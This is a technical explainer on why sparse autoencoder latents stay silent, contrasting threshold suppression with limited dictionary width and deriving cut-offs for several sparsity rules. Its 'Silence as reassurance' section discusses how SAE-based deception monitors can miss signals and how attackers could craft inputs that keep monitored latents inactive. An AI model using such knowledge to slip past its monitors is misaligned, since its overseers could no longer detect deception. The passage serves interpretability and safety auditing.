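# Silent features in sparse autoencoders: activation thresholds versus limited dictionary capacity

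## What a silent latent can and cannot show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity with a few active units out of thousands or even millions. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept a person could name, such as text in French or the mention of a dog. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks compute internally. Most work with SAEs starts from the units that are on. Units that are off are harder to interpret, because a unit can be off for several different reasons and its output is zero in every case.

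The texts that activate a unit show what it responds to, but not what it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a unit labeled as responding to harmful requests because the texts that activate it most strongly are all harmful requests. The unit could still stay at zero when a user sends a new harmful request. To measure such misses, Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model fifteen texts that activate a given unit, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the unit. Most units did well, but among 1,347 units with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

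As far as people could judge, the new texts were not the reason the units stayed silent. In a blinded test, human raters called 79% of the texts that had failed to trigger their unit indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% for genuine activating examples. The counts come from a filtered sample (about a fifth of the units drawn, probably the simpler ones), so they are weak evidence of how common such misses are in the whole SAE. The raters also judged only the text, so their ratings don't show whether the network encoded the same concept in the new texts as in the real examples.

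### From activations to latents

When a language model reads a text, it produces a list of numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). This list is the activation, x. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this "linear representation hypothesis", x is roughly a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of concept directions, where each weight is the strength of one concept on this input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

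A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Networks appear to store more than d concepts, which is called superposition, so some of the directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a reading along one concept's direction also picks up every overlapping concept that is present. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "wolf" both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.2. A wolf signal of strength 5 then produces a dog reading of 1 in a text without any dog. A cut-off slightly above 1 removes this false reading, but it also removes a real dog signal of strength 0.8.

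An SAE applies a cut-off of this kind in the middle of its computation. In the form that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, use, with slightly different symbols, there are three steps:

a = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

z = τ(a)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts the offset b_dec from the activation x. It then takes the dot product of the result with each row of W_enc, which is one unit's encoder direction, and adds the bias b_enc. This gives a, a vector with one pre-activation per unit. The sparsity rule τ keeps some pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Depending on the design, it keeps those that exceed a fixed or learned threshold, or those that rank highest among the units. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that unit's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, and sums the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training reduces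 the reconstruction error, x − x̂, while keeping the number of active units small.

The literature uses "feature" for two different things. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) reserves the word for the human-interpretable concept and calls the SAE's own units "latents". This section uses "concept" and "latent", because the problem is a mismatch between the two. The dictionary is the full set of decoder directions, and its width is the number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. A latent's recall for a concept is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the latent fires. The sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured is similar, but uses look-alike texts instead of a labelled set.

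The SAE in their main analysis has a width of about one million and an L0 of 107, so on a typical token about 9,999 of every 10,000 latents are silent. Nearly all of these zeros are uninteresting. A particular zero becomes interesting when there is some independent reason to expect the latent's concept.

A zero activation gives very little information. After the sparsity rule is applied, a latent whose pre-activation was just below the threshold and one whose pre-activation was far below it both have a value of zero, and neither contributes to the reconstruction. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept, there is no value to inspect. In all three cases the concept is missing from the list of active latents, so a reader of that list can't distinguish them.

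### Why a latent may be silent

A silent latent may not be an error. A reader can see a concept in a text that the network does not encode at this layer and token. Bolik and colleagues gave language models short sentences such as "This is a shovel", added adjectives such as "yellow" one at a time, and compared which latents fired on the noun. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the bare noun typically went silent. When the team applied the same SAE to earlier layers of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, up to roughly 60% of the lost latents were active there. The network may have used that information in earlier layers and no longer encoded it at the layer where the latents were silent, but this does not explain the rest of the lost latents.

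The label may also be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a latent's description as a hypothesis to be tested on held-out examples and near misses. If the latent labelled "harmful requests" actually tracks requests about weapons, it should be silent on a request about fraud. Tian and colleagues used only examples in their prompts because adding automatically written descriptions produced texts that triggered the latents less often. They suspected that the descriptions were sometimes too general.

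In the remaining explanations, the network encodes the concept but the SAE fails to show it. First, the dictionary may have a latent for the concept whose pre-activation responded, but the sparsity rule set it to zero, as with the faint dog above. Second, the dictionary may have no such latent. Third, a different latent may carry the concept. In absorption, a latent for one particular word takes over the direction of a general latent, so the general latent stays off on that word. Chanin et al. found absorption in latents that looked clean by ordinary inspection.

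A latent with a good decoder direction can also miss its concept because of an encoder error. Classical sparse coding searches, separately for each input, for the best short combination of dictionary directions. An SAE replaces this search with a single multiplication by a fixed matrix, which takes much less compute but sometimes gives the wrong answer. The resulting loss is called the amortisation gap.

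### Two mechanisms

Most of the argument over silent latents turns on two of these explanations, and they are claims about different things.

Threshold suppression occurs on a particular input x when the activation encodes a concept and some latent i in the dictionary represents it, but the sparsity rule sets z_i = 0. The same latent may fire on other inputs, so its recall for the concept is below 1 but not necessarily close to zero. Its pre-activation on x can still be inspected, since it is computed before the sparsity rule is applied.

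Capacity-driven loss occurs when the dictionary is too narrow to represent all the concepts the network encodes, leaving some without a latent. A missing concept has no pre-activation, so changing the input or lowering the activation threshold won't recover it. Its share of the activation ends up in the reconstruction error or spread across latents that represent other things. Latents in narrow dictionaries are known to mix in parts of correlated concepts, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) presents evidence that this gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

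Real cases are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. A latent may represent a concept only partially, because its decoder direction may be only partly aligned with that concept. When a latent exists but its activation is zero, the sparsity rule always produces that zero, even if absorption or encoder error had already lowered the pre-activation. Threshold suppression therefore describes where the signal disappears, which is not always the root cause. Lowering the threshold would help only where the pre-activation still carries useful signal.

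### Four bottlenecks and one warning

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the same problem for a researcher who looks for a latent, say for a grammatical distinction, and does not find one. They separate four bottlenecks. The first is representation, since the chosen layer may not hold the distinction, or may hold it in a shape that no single direction fits, such as a plane or a curve. The second is sparse allocation, which determines which latents can take part in each reconstruction and includes threshold suppression. The third is training coverage, since an SAE cannot reliably learn a concept that its training activations rarely or never contain. The fourth is inference, where the encoder selects latents less well than a proper search for each input would. They advise varying the suspected bottleneck while holding the others fixed.

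The four do not include a separate entry for dictionary width. Loss from limited capacity is most similar to loss from poor coverage, since both leave the dictionary without a latent for the concept, but the remedy for poor coverage is more examples of the concept, while the remedy for limited capacity is more latents. The two problems overlap in practice because a concept that is rare in training adds little to the training loss, so a narrow dictionary gains little by using a latent on it.

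The sparsity setting can also change which directions the dictionary learns. The survey reports a synthetic experiment with 128 known concepts in which an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents per input recovered 98.4% of the concepts when that number was 20, but only 23.4% when it was 50. A latent's absence from a trained SAE therefore doesn't by itself show that the dictionary was too narrow.

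Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that an inactive latent does not justify concluding that the information is absent, because a concept can be split across several latents or absorbed by a more specific one. A result from image models is consistent with this. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares a linear classifier on the original activations with the best combinations of SAE latents, using Imagenette, a small set of photographs. The classifier reached an F1 score (a joint measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.998, against 0.897 and 0.752 for two kinds of SAE. The comparison favors the classifier, which learned from labels and was scored on the data it had learned from. Still, the activations clearly contained the information, and the latents tested recovered only part of it.

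### Three meanings of "suppression"

In its older and more common usage, "feature suppression" means that a latent fires too weakly, not that it stays silent. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives the effect from a toy case with a single concept whose true strength is 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of c times the latent's value a. The total, (a − 1)² + ca, is smallest at a = 1 − c/2 instead of at 1. This effect is also called shrinkage, which *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines as the systematic underestimation of activations.

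In the toy case, the sparsity penalty causes both shrinkage and silence. It subtracts a constant amount whatever the concept's strength, so a concept weaker than that constant leaves the latent silent. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a study of how transformers signal concepts, also attributes both effects to the penalty, which suppresses weak responses and shrinks the ones that survive.

Bolik and colleagues use "suppression" in yet another way. They looked at the pre-activations of the latents that went silent when "shovel" became "yellow shovel", and called a latent suppressed only if its pre-activation was strongly negative, as if something in the activation pointed against it. They counted values in a narrow band around zero as weak alignment. The edge of the band was the latent's own learned threshold where the SAE had one, and 0.1 otherwise. Around 80% of the lost latents that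 had been active at earlier layers fell inside this band at the noun, so the team concluded that these latents had mostly been removed, not suppressed.

Under the threshold-suppression account, the conclusion is nearly the opposite. A latent with a pre-activation of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1 is a clear candidate for suppression if the 0.05 reflects the concept. That is hard to establish, because the pre-activation would also be near zero if the concept were absent. A value between zero and the threshold is therefore not enough to distinguish a faint signal from none.

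### Silence as reassurance

These distinctions matter most when someone concludes that a model was not deceiving anyone because no deception latent fired. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial coverage among the risks of interpretability for AI safety. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. They also note that a monitor built on SAE latents can miss dangerous activations without raising any error, and that attackers who know which latents it watches may construct inputs that leave those latents inactive. An auditor's next step depends on why the latent is silent. If the sparsity rule is suppressing a faint signal, reading the pre-activations or setting a lower alarm level may bring it back, but with more false alarms. If the dictionary has no latent for the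 concept, changing the alarm level will not help, and the auditor needs a different dictionary or a classifier trained on labelled examples of the behaviour.

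## How sparsity rules silence a latent that exists

In threshold suppression, a latent's pre-activation falls below a cut-off. Each sparsity rule sets this cut-off differently, and simple algebra gives its value for a fixed dictionary. Assume that every concept has its own latent, that the decoder directions d₁, d₂ and so on are orthonormal (length 1 and at right angles to each other), that the encoder reads along the same directions, and that the offset b_dec is zero. In real training, the penalty also affects which latents the SAE learns, but this derivation leaves out that effect.

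An activation that contains concepts with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on is then x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …. Because the directions meet at right angles, the squared reconstruction error splits into one term per latent:

‖x − x̂‖² = (s₁ − z₁)² + (s₂ − z₂)² + …

The best value for each latent therefore depends only on its own concept, unless the sparsity rule makes latents compete with each other.

### Penalties on size and on number

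The L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of all latent values to the squared error. For a single latent, training has to minimise (s − z)² + λz over values of z that are zero or positive. The slope of this expression in z is −2(s − z) + λ, which equals zero at z = s − λ/2. If s is smaller than λ/2, that solution would be negative, so the best allowed value is zero:

z = max(0, s − λ/2)

This extends the earlier toy case of shrinkage to a concept of any strength. Signal processing calls it soft thresholding.

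The L0 penalty charges a fixed price λ for each active latent, whatever its value. A silent latent leaves an error of s². An active one can take the value s, which leaves no error but costs λ. Keeping the latent pays only if s² > λ:

z = s if s > √λ, and otherwise z = 0

An L0 penalty applies hard thresholding, so concepts above the cut-off keep their full strength. Either penalty can produce any cut-off c, with λ = 2c for L1 or λ = c² for L0. At the same cut-off, both silence exactly the same concepts.

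The effect of λ depends on the rest of the loss function. For example, if the training code divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d, the L1 cut-off becomes λd/2. With d = 512, a weight of 0.002 then removes 0.512 from every concept instead of 0.001. The length of the decoder directions also matters. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that an SAE could halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all its latent values and doubling its decoder directions. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the directions at length 1 or weight each latent's value by the length of its direction.

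A plain ReLU only sets negative pre-activations to zero, so an SAE that uses one has to subtract λ/2 earlier, in the encoder bias. As a result, a silent latent can have a negative pre-activation even when the activation points towards the concept. If the bias is −1 and the activation contains the concept at strength 0.8, the pre-activation is −0.2. In an SAE with a separate threshold and no bias, it would be +0.8. Comparing pre-activations across designs therefore requires subtracting the bias first.

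### A learned threshold for each latent

JumpReLU is hard thresholding with a separate learned threshold θᵢ for each latent. It leaves the pre-activation aᵢ unchanged if aᵢ exceeds θᵢ and otherwise outputs zero. Since the training loss is the squared error plus an L0 penalty weighted by λ, every threshold should end up at √λ in the orthonormal case.

Ordinary gradient descent can't find this value, because a tiny change in θᵢ has no effect on an input unless its pre-activation sits right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues instead use the average loss over all inputs, which does change smoothly with θᵢ. Its derivative is

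(E[Jᵢ | aᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

Here pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of latent i's pre-activations at the threshold, taken across inputs, and Jᵢ is the squared error that latent i removes when it switches on at θᵢ. The threshold settles where the average squared error removed by a latent that only just fires equals the penalty λ. With orthonormal directions, that error is θᵢ², so θᵢ = √λ again.

By the same formula, a latent gets a higher threshold when its direction overlaps with others and it picks up more interference. Suppose that three quarters of the inputs landing exactly on a latent's threshold contain the concept at that strength. The other quarter contain only interference from other concepts, which other latents already reconstruct correctly. Switching the latent on removes θ² of error in the genuine cases and adds θ² in the false ones. The average gain is 0.75θ² − 0.25θ² = 0.5θ², which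 equals λ when θ = √(2λ). For λ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1.22 to 1.73, so genuine signals between those values go silent along with the false ones. If half or more of the borderline cases are false, switching the latent on brings no average gain, and training pushes the threshold higher.

In practice, training estimates the derivative from inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* uses a window 0.001 wide, with activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. If a latent's pre-activation rarely falls in the window, training has little information about where to set its threshold.

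He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used JumpReLU in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* for SAEs on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. They trained towards a target number of active latents (80 or 160) instead of setting the penalty per active latent directly. *Jumping Ahead* describes a penalty for this purpose that grows with the squared relative gap between the actual number and the target. Under such a penalty, √λ no longer gives the cut-off, because training moves the thresholds until the number is close to the target.

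### Cutting by rank

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so it has no fixed threshold. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the method for image classification, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The loss is the squared error, with no sparsity penalty. If the directions are orthonormal, silencing a latent of strength s adds s² to the error, so an SAE that can activate only k latents does best by keeping the k strongest.

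TopK keeps a latent only if fewer than k other latents have a larger pre-activation. The latent's cut-off is therefore the k-th largest pre-activation among the others, which changes with every input. With k = 32, a latent with a pre-activation of 2 is silent on a token where 32 others are larger. On a token with very little content, a latent can fire at 0.1 because few others are larger. TopK keeps k latents on every token, so it can drop real concepts when the token is complicated and keep noise when it is simple.

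*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosened this rule by ranking pre-activations across a whole training batch. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest, so some inputs can have more than k active latents and others fewer. During training, whether a latent fires on one input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose a batch has two inputs and k = 2, so four latents can be active in total. If the first input has strengths 4, 3 and 1 and the second has 2 and 0.5, the rule keeps 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the second input instead has strengths 3.5, 2.5 and 2, the rule keeps 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, and the latent with strength 1 goes silent even though its input hasn't changed.

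An SAE in use can't depend on a batch in this way, so Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest positive value that survives in each of many batches and use the result as one fixed threshold for all latents. In the two batches above, the smallest survivors are 1 and 2.5, so the threshold would be 1.75. The concept of strength 1 would then always be silent, even though it fired in one of the batches. Real batches are far larger (4,096 in their experiments), which makes the cut-off much steadier. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, calls the fixed-threshold form equivalent to the batch rule. That is reasonable on average, but a value close to the cut-off can still be kept in training and silenced in use, or the reverse.

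### One input under four rules

The table shows these differences on a single input with three concepts, A, B and C, of strengths 4, 3 and 1. It also gives the output when B is missing and when C is twice as strong.

| Rule | A = 4, B = 3, C = 1 | Without B: A = 4, C = 1 | Stronger C: A = 4, B = 3, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| L0, λ = 1.5 | 4, 3, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 3, 2 |
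| TopK, k = 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 3, 0 |
| BatchTopK in use, threshold 1.75 | 4, 3, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 3, 2 |

C is silent on the original input under every rule. Only L1 also shrinks A and B. Removing B activates C only under TopK, where B occupied one of the two places. Doubling C's strength activates it under every rule except TopK, where C still ranks third.

The reconstruction errors differ too. Under L0, TopK and BatchTopK, the error on the original input is just the missing concept C, a vector of length 1. Under L1, it is the sum of all three directions, because A, B and C are each reconstructed 1 too small. Someone searching the L1 error for missing concepts would find A and B as prominently as C, even though the latents for A and B are active.

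### Why SAEs need a cut-off

Under superposition, latents also pick up interference from other concepts. If all directions were orthogonal, a latent would be exactly zero when its concept is absent, and a ReLU without a bias could detect every concept, however weak.

A rough estimate of this interference treats the directions as random. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product that averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. An active concept of strength f therefore shifts another latent's pre-activation by about f/√d, upwards or downwards. The shifts from n active concepts partly cancel, and because they are independent, their squares add. The total disturbance has a typical size of

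f√(n/d)

For 50 active concepts of strength 1 in 2,304 dimensions (the size of the activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B), this is about 0.15.

That is small next to a strength of 1, but an SAE has many latents that could fire by mistake. The next table shows thresholds of two, three and four times the typical disturbance, for an SAE with 65,536 latents and disturbances that follow a bell curve.

| Threshold | False alarms per token | Recall for a concept of strength 0.5 |
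|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | about 1,490 | 92% |
| 0.44 | about 88 | 65% |
| 0.59 | about 2 | 27% |

At the middle threshold, false alarms outnumber the 50 concepts present. The highest threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but misses the weak concept almost three times out of four, while a concept of strength 1 still passes more than 99% of the time. Lowering a threshold therefore detects weak concepts more often but also produces more false alarms, and the number of false alarms rises with the width of the dictionary. With 16 million latents, the highest threshold would let through about 500 false alarms per token instead of two.

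Real directions aren't random, so the estimate is too optimistic for related concepts. In the earlier example, the directions for "dog" and "wolf" had a dot product of 0.2, nearly ten times the typical value for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. An SAE's encoder directions can differ from its decoder directions, so training can tilt the dog latent's encoder away from "wolf" to reduce the false reading. But training can't do this for every pair of concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions.

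Interference can also silence a latent by lowering its pre-activation. If C has a strength of 1.4 and B, at strength 3, has a dot product of −0.1 with it, B lowers C's pre-activation to 1.1. This is below the L0 cut-off of 1.22, so C goes silent. Removing B restores C's pre-activation to 1.4, and C fires again. When a latent comes back after another concept leaves the text, the cause may therefore be interference rather than the competition for places that the first table might suggest.

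Some evidence suggests that harder cut-offs remove false alarms in trained SAEs. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU at the same width and a similar number of active latents, using an automatic method that describes each latent by short patterns of tokens. For TopK, the descriptions covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of each latent's activations, and their precision was only slightly lower (over 0.9 times that for ReLU). The researchers take this as a sign that TopK has fewer spurious activations. But the test can't fully separate noise from faint examples of the concept. Removing weak but genuine activations would also make a latent easier to describe if those activations occurred in unusual contexts that the patterns missed.

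### Shrinkage and its remedies

In a ReLU SAE, the encoder bias that blocks interference also lowers the activation of every concept that passes the threshold. Blocking interference of up to 0.59 requires a bias of −0.59, which reduces a concept of strength 1 to 0.41. This effect is called shrinkage, and for some time it was the best-known flaw of the L1 penalty.

The Gated SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024 splits the encoder into two paths. One decides which latents are active, and the other estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the first. Because the paths read along the same directions and differ only in their biases and scales, the result is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder trained with a different loss. When the team checked for shrinkage, reconstructions from ReLU SAEs were systematically too short, increasingly so as the penalty grew,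 while those from Gated SAEs had about the right length. Gated SAEs also needed roughly half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Later that year, JumpReLU SAEs separated activation from strength using the threshold alone and replaced the L1 penalty with L0. On Gemma 2 9B, they reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at the same number of active latents, and about as well as TopK or slightly better.

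None of this brings back a silent latent by itself. In the three-concept example, moving from L1 to L0 raises A from 3 to 4 and B from 2 to 3, but C stays at zero. Multiplying each latent's value by a constant to correct shrinkage in a trained SAE can't help either, because zero times any constant is zero. Using the better method to get the same reconstruction from half as many active latents produces more zeros than before.

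Shrinkage is only part of the damage that L1 does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took ReLU SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, froze their directions, and learned new scales and shifts for the active latents. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. They concluded that the rest of the gap comes from the Gated SAE's better encoder and decoder directions.

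### One step towards the best code

The cut-offs for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK can all be derived from a single calculation. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) starts from the search for the best code z in classical sparse coding, which is often solved with the proximal gradient method. Each step first changes the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then applies a "proximal operator", which finds the best compromise between staying close to that new code and keeping the sparsity penalty low.

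If the search starts at z = 0 and takes one step of size 1, the result has the form of an SAE encoder, a matrix multiplication followed by a sparsity rule. Zhu and colleagues proved that, when the code must be non-negative, an L1 penalty gives a ReLU with a constant subtracted from its input, an L0 penalty gives JumpReLU, and a hard limit of k active latents gives TopK. Their loss halves the squared error, so the L1 and L0 cut-offs are λ and √(2λ) instead of the λ/2 and √λ derived above. They don't cover BatchTopK, but at inference it is a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent.

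One step reaches the best code when the directions are orthonormal, but not when they overlap. In the dog and wolf example, the text contains "wolf" at strength 5 and no dog. If we ignore the penalty, the first step gives readings of 5 for the wolf latent and 1 for the dog latent. Together these reconstruct too much, because the wolf latent alone accounts for everything in the dog direction. The second step lowers the dog reading to 0 and the wolf reading to 4.8, and later steps settle close to 0 and 5. Because these extra steps remove the false dog reading without a cut-off above 1, they could also keep a real dog signal of 0.8 in another text. An SAE that takes only one step needs the higher cut-off, which would remove that signal. Some of the silence blamed on thresholds is therefore another effect of the amortisation gap, since it comes from computing the code in a single pass.

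Zhu and colleagues also point to the requirement that codes be non-negative. Some concepts may have two ends, such as male and female, that lie in opposite directions. A latent that points towards "male" gets a strongly negative pre-activation on a text about a woman, and every rule discussed here turns that into zero, so an ordinary SAE needs a second latent for "female". Their variant, AbsTopK, keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, and they show one latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. If an ordinary SAE lacks the second latent, lowering the threshold to zero won't recover "female", because the first latent's pre-activation is negative.

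### What each rule takes for granted

Each rule works well only if concepts are arranged in the activations in a particular way. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) formalizes this with a latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which it fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this set has a flat boundary because a latent fires whenever a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a constant. Both rules therefore work well only if a flat boundary can separate activations with the concept from those without it.

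Suppose medium values along a direction correspond to one concept and high values to another. A latent that reads this direction fires on both concepts if its threshold is low and misses the first if its threshold is high. No single threshold gives good recall without false alarms, even though the dictionary has the right direction. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a summary of this work, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write that a latent will never activate for a concept that doesn't fit the rule's geometry. Their tests support a weaker claim. On artificial data with a concept that no flat boundary can separate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores, which can result from false alarms as well as silence.

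Which latents TopK keeps depends more on an activation's direction than on its length. If the encoder has no bias, as in Gao and colleagues' version, doubling an activation (measured from the offset) doubles every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged. Under JumpReLU, the same doubling can push more latents over their thresholds. In the three-concept example, dividing the input by three gives strengths of about 1.33, 1 and 0.33. The L0 rule with λ = 1.5 then silences both B and C, while TopK still keeps A and B. TopK therefore suits cases where concepts differ in direction and an activation's length carries little meaning.

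TopK's more questionable assumption is that every token needs the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues argue that some concepts need one dimension and others many, and in their artificial data TopK reconstructed a concept poorly when it had more than k dimensions. BatchTopK SAEs can use a different number of latents for each input, and Bussmann and colleagues found that theirs used from one latent to more than 80. The low counts came mainly from the marker that opens each text, which contains almost no information. This flexibility improved reconstruction over TopK in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B at the same average number of active latents, but the team didn't measure whether it improved the recall of any particular concept.

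A weakness of BatchTopK is that all latents share one threshold at inference. If some latents receive more interference than others, the shared threshold is too low for them and too high for the rest. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes this as having too many and too few active latents at the same time. In its comparison of trained SAEs, BatchTopK thresholds were much higher than JumpReLU thresholds and, as expected, fell as the number of active latents increased. JumpReLU thresholds rose instead and varied more between latents. The encoder biases rose too, so the higher thresholds may partly cancel the higher biases. The wider spread fits with JumpReLU adapting each threshold to its own latent, which the paper suggests is one reason JumpReLU works better when many latents are active.

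Under all these rules, whether a concept is kept also depends on how much squared error it removes, and a faint concept removes little even if the language model relies on it heavily. Results from the Qwen3 SAEs hint that this matters. When He and colleagues raised the target from 80 to 160 active latents, the share of variance explained changed only a little, but replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction generally did less harm to the model's predictions. The extra latents may have carried weak signals that the model uses. However, He and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each target, so the improvement could also come from differences in the directions the SAEs learned.

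## How limited width leaves a concept without a latent

When a network encodes more concepts than an SAE has latents, the training loss determines which concepts get no latent. We can see how by keeping the orthonormal directions used to derive the cut-offs, leaving out the sparsity rule for now, and assuming that each latent represents at most one concept.

### Which concepts get a latent

Suppose concept i occurs in a share pᵢ of the inputs, always with strength sᵢ. If it has a latent, the SAE reconstructs it exactly. If not, every occurrence adds sᵢ² to the squared error. Averaged over all inputs, a latent for concept i therefore saves

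pᵢsᵢ²

Because the directions are orthogonal, the savings add up, so an SAE with N latents does best by covering the N concepts with the largest savings. If a concept's strength varies, sᵢ² becomes its average squared strength over the inputs that contain it.

The table applies this rule to the earlier concepts A, B and C and two new ones, D and E.

| Concept | Frequency | Strength | Error per missed occurrence | Average saving |
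|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.10 | 3 | 9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.002 | 3 | 9 | 0.018 |

An SAE with four latents leaves out E because E occurs in only one input in 500, though it is as strong as B. An SAE with three latents also leaves out C, which is common, because it is faint.

Losing E barely changes the overall reconstruction scores. The five savings sum to 4.418, the average squared length of the activation, so an SAE without E still reconstructs 99.6% of it.

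These frequencies are measured in the training data, so a different dataset can change which concepts get a latent. E would overtake C if it occurred in more than about 1.1% of the inputs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) notes that standard SAEs represent rare concepts poorly, and proposes specialised SAEs for rare, domain-specific ones.

If C and E never occur together, pointing one latent between them saves a weighted average of 0.10 and 0.018, which is less than a latent for C alone would save. This calculation changes when concepts tend to occur together, which is how feature hedging can arise.

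*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives a version of this rule in which every concept has strength 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath assume that each concept has its own subspace at right angles to the others, and that each latent fires for only one concept, with a decoder direction inside that concept's subspace. They acknowledge that absorption and overlapping directions violate these assumptions. With a sparsity penalty λ, a latent for concept i then lowers the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the N most frequent concepts get the N latents. They note that this agrees with an earlier finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

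Their model also shows how much width rare concepts might require. If the i-th most frequent concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the part of the loss that more latents could remove falls as N^−α, where N is the number of latents. With α = 0.5, halving that part of the loss takes four times as many latents, and reaching concepts ten times rarer takes about 4.6 times as many.

Nobody knows α for real networks. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, by how often they fire. On a logarithmic plot, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which the researchers took to mean an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula, frequency falls with exponent 1 + α, so these slopes would strictly imply a negative α. They also warn that latent frequencies may differ from concept frequencies, for instance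 because of absorption.

### A silenced concept and a missing one

C's latent is still worth having if the SAE with latents for A, B, C and D uses a TopK rule with k = 2. If the concepts occur independently, C ranks in the top two on about 97% of the inputs that contain it, so its latent saves 0.097 instead of 0.10.

On an input with A, B and C, however, C's latent is silent because A and B take both places. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls this rank interference. On an input with A and E, only A's latent is active, and E is not represented because the dictionary has no direction for it. The table shows what a larger k or a fifth latent would change.

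| SAE | Input A + B + C | Input A + E |
|---|---|---|
| Four latents, k = 2 | A and B fire, C is silent | A fires, E has no latent |
| Four latents, k = 3 | A, B and C fire | A fires, E has no latent |
| Five latents, k = 2 | A and B fire, C is silent | A and E fire |

Raising k restores C and does nothing for E. A fifth latent restores E and does nothing for C.

The reconstruction error for C has length 1 and points along the decoder direction of C's latent. The error for E has length 3 and is perpendicular to all four decoder directions, so no change to the latent values can reduce it.

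This contrast is less clear when directions overlap. Suppose E's direction has a dot product of 0.2 with D's. On the input with A and E, D's latent then gets a pre-activation of 0.6, and TopK keeps it because only A's latent has a larger one. D's latent is therefore active on an input that doesn't contain D, and the length of the error falls only from 3 to about 2.94. Real SAEs usually have more latents than the activation has dimensions, so almost any error will point partly along some decoder direction, whether or not the missing concept has a latent.

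### When sparsity costs a concept its latent

Like limited width, an L0 penalty can keep a concept out of the dictionary, because it adds λ to the loss each time a latent fires. For a concept above the cut-off (sᵢ² > λ), a latent lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(sᵢ² − λ). Below the cut-off, firing would add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so a latent can't lower the loss.

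| L0 penalty λ | A | B | C | D | E | Missing with four latents | A fifth latent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.018 | E | E |
| 0.9 | 3.02 | 0.81 | 0.010 | 0.155 | 0.016 | C | C |
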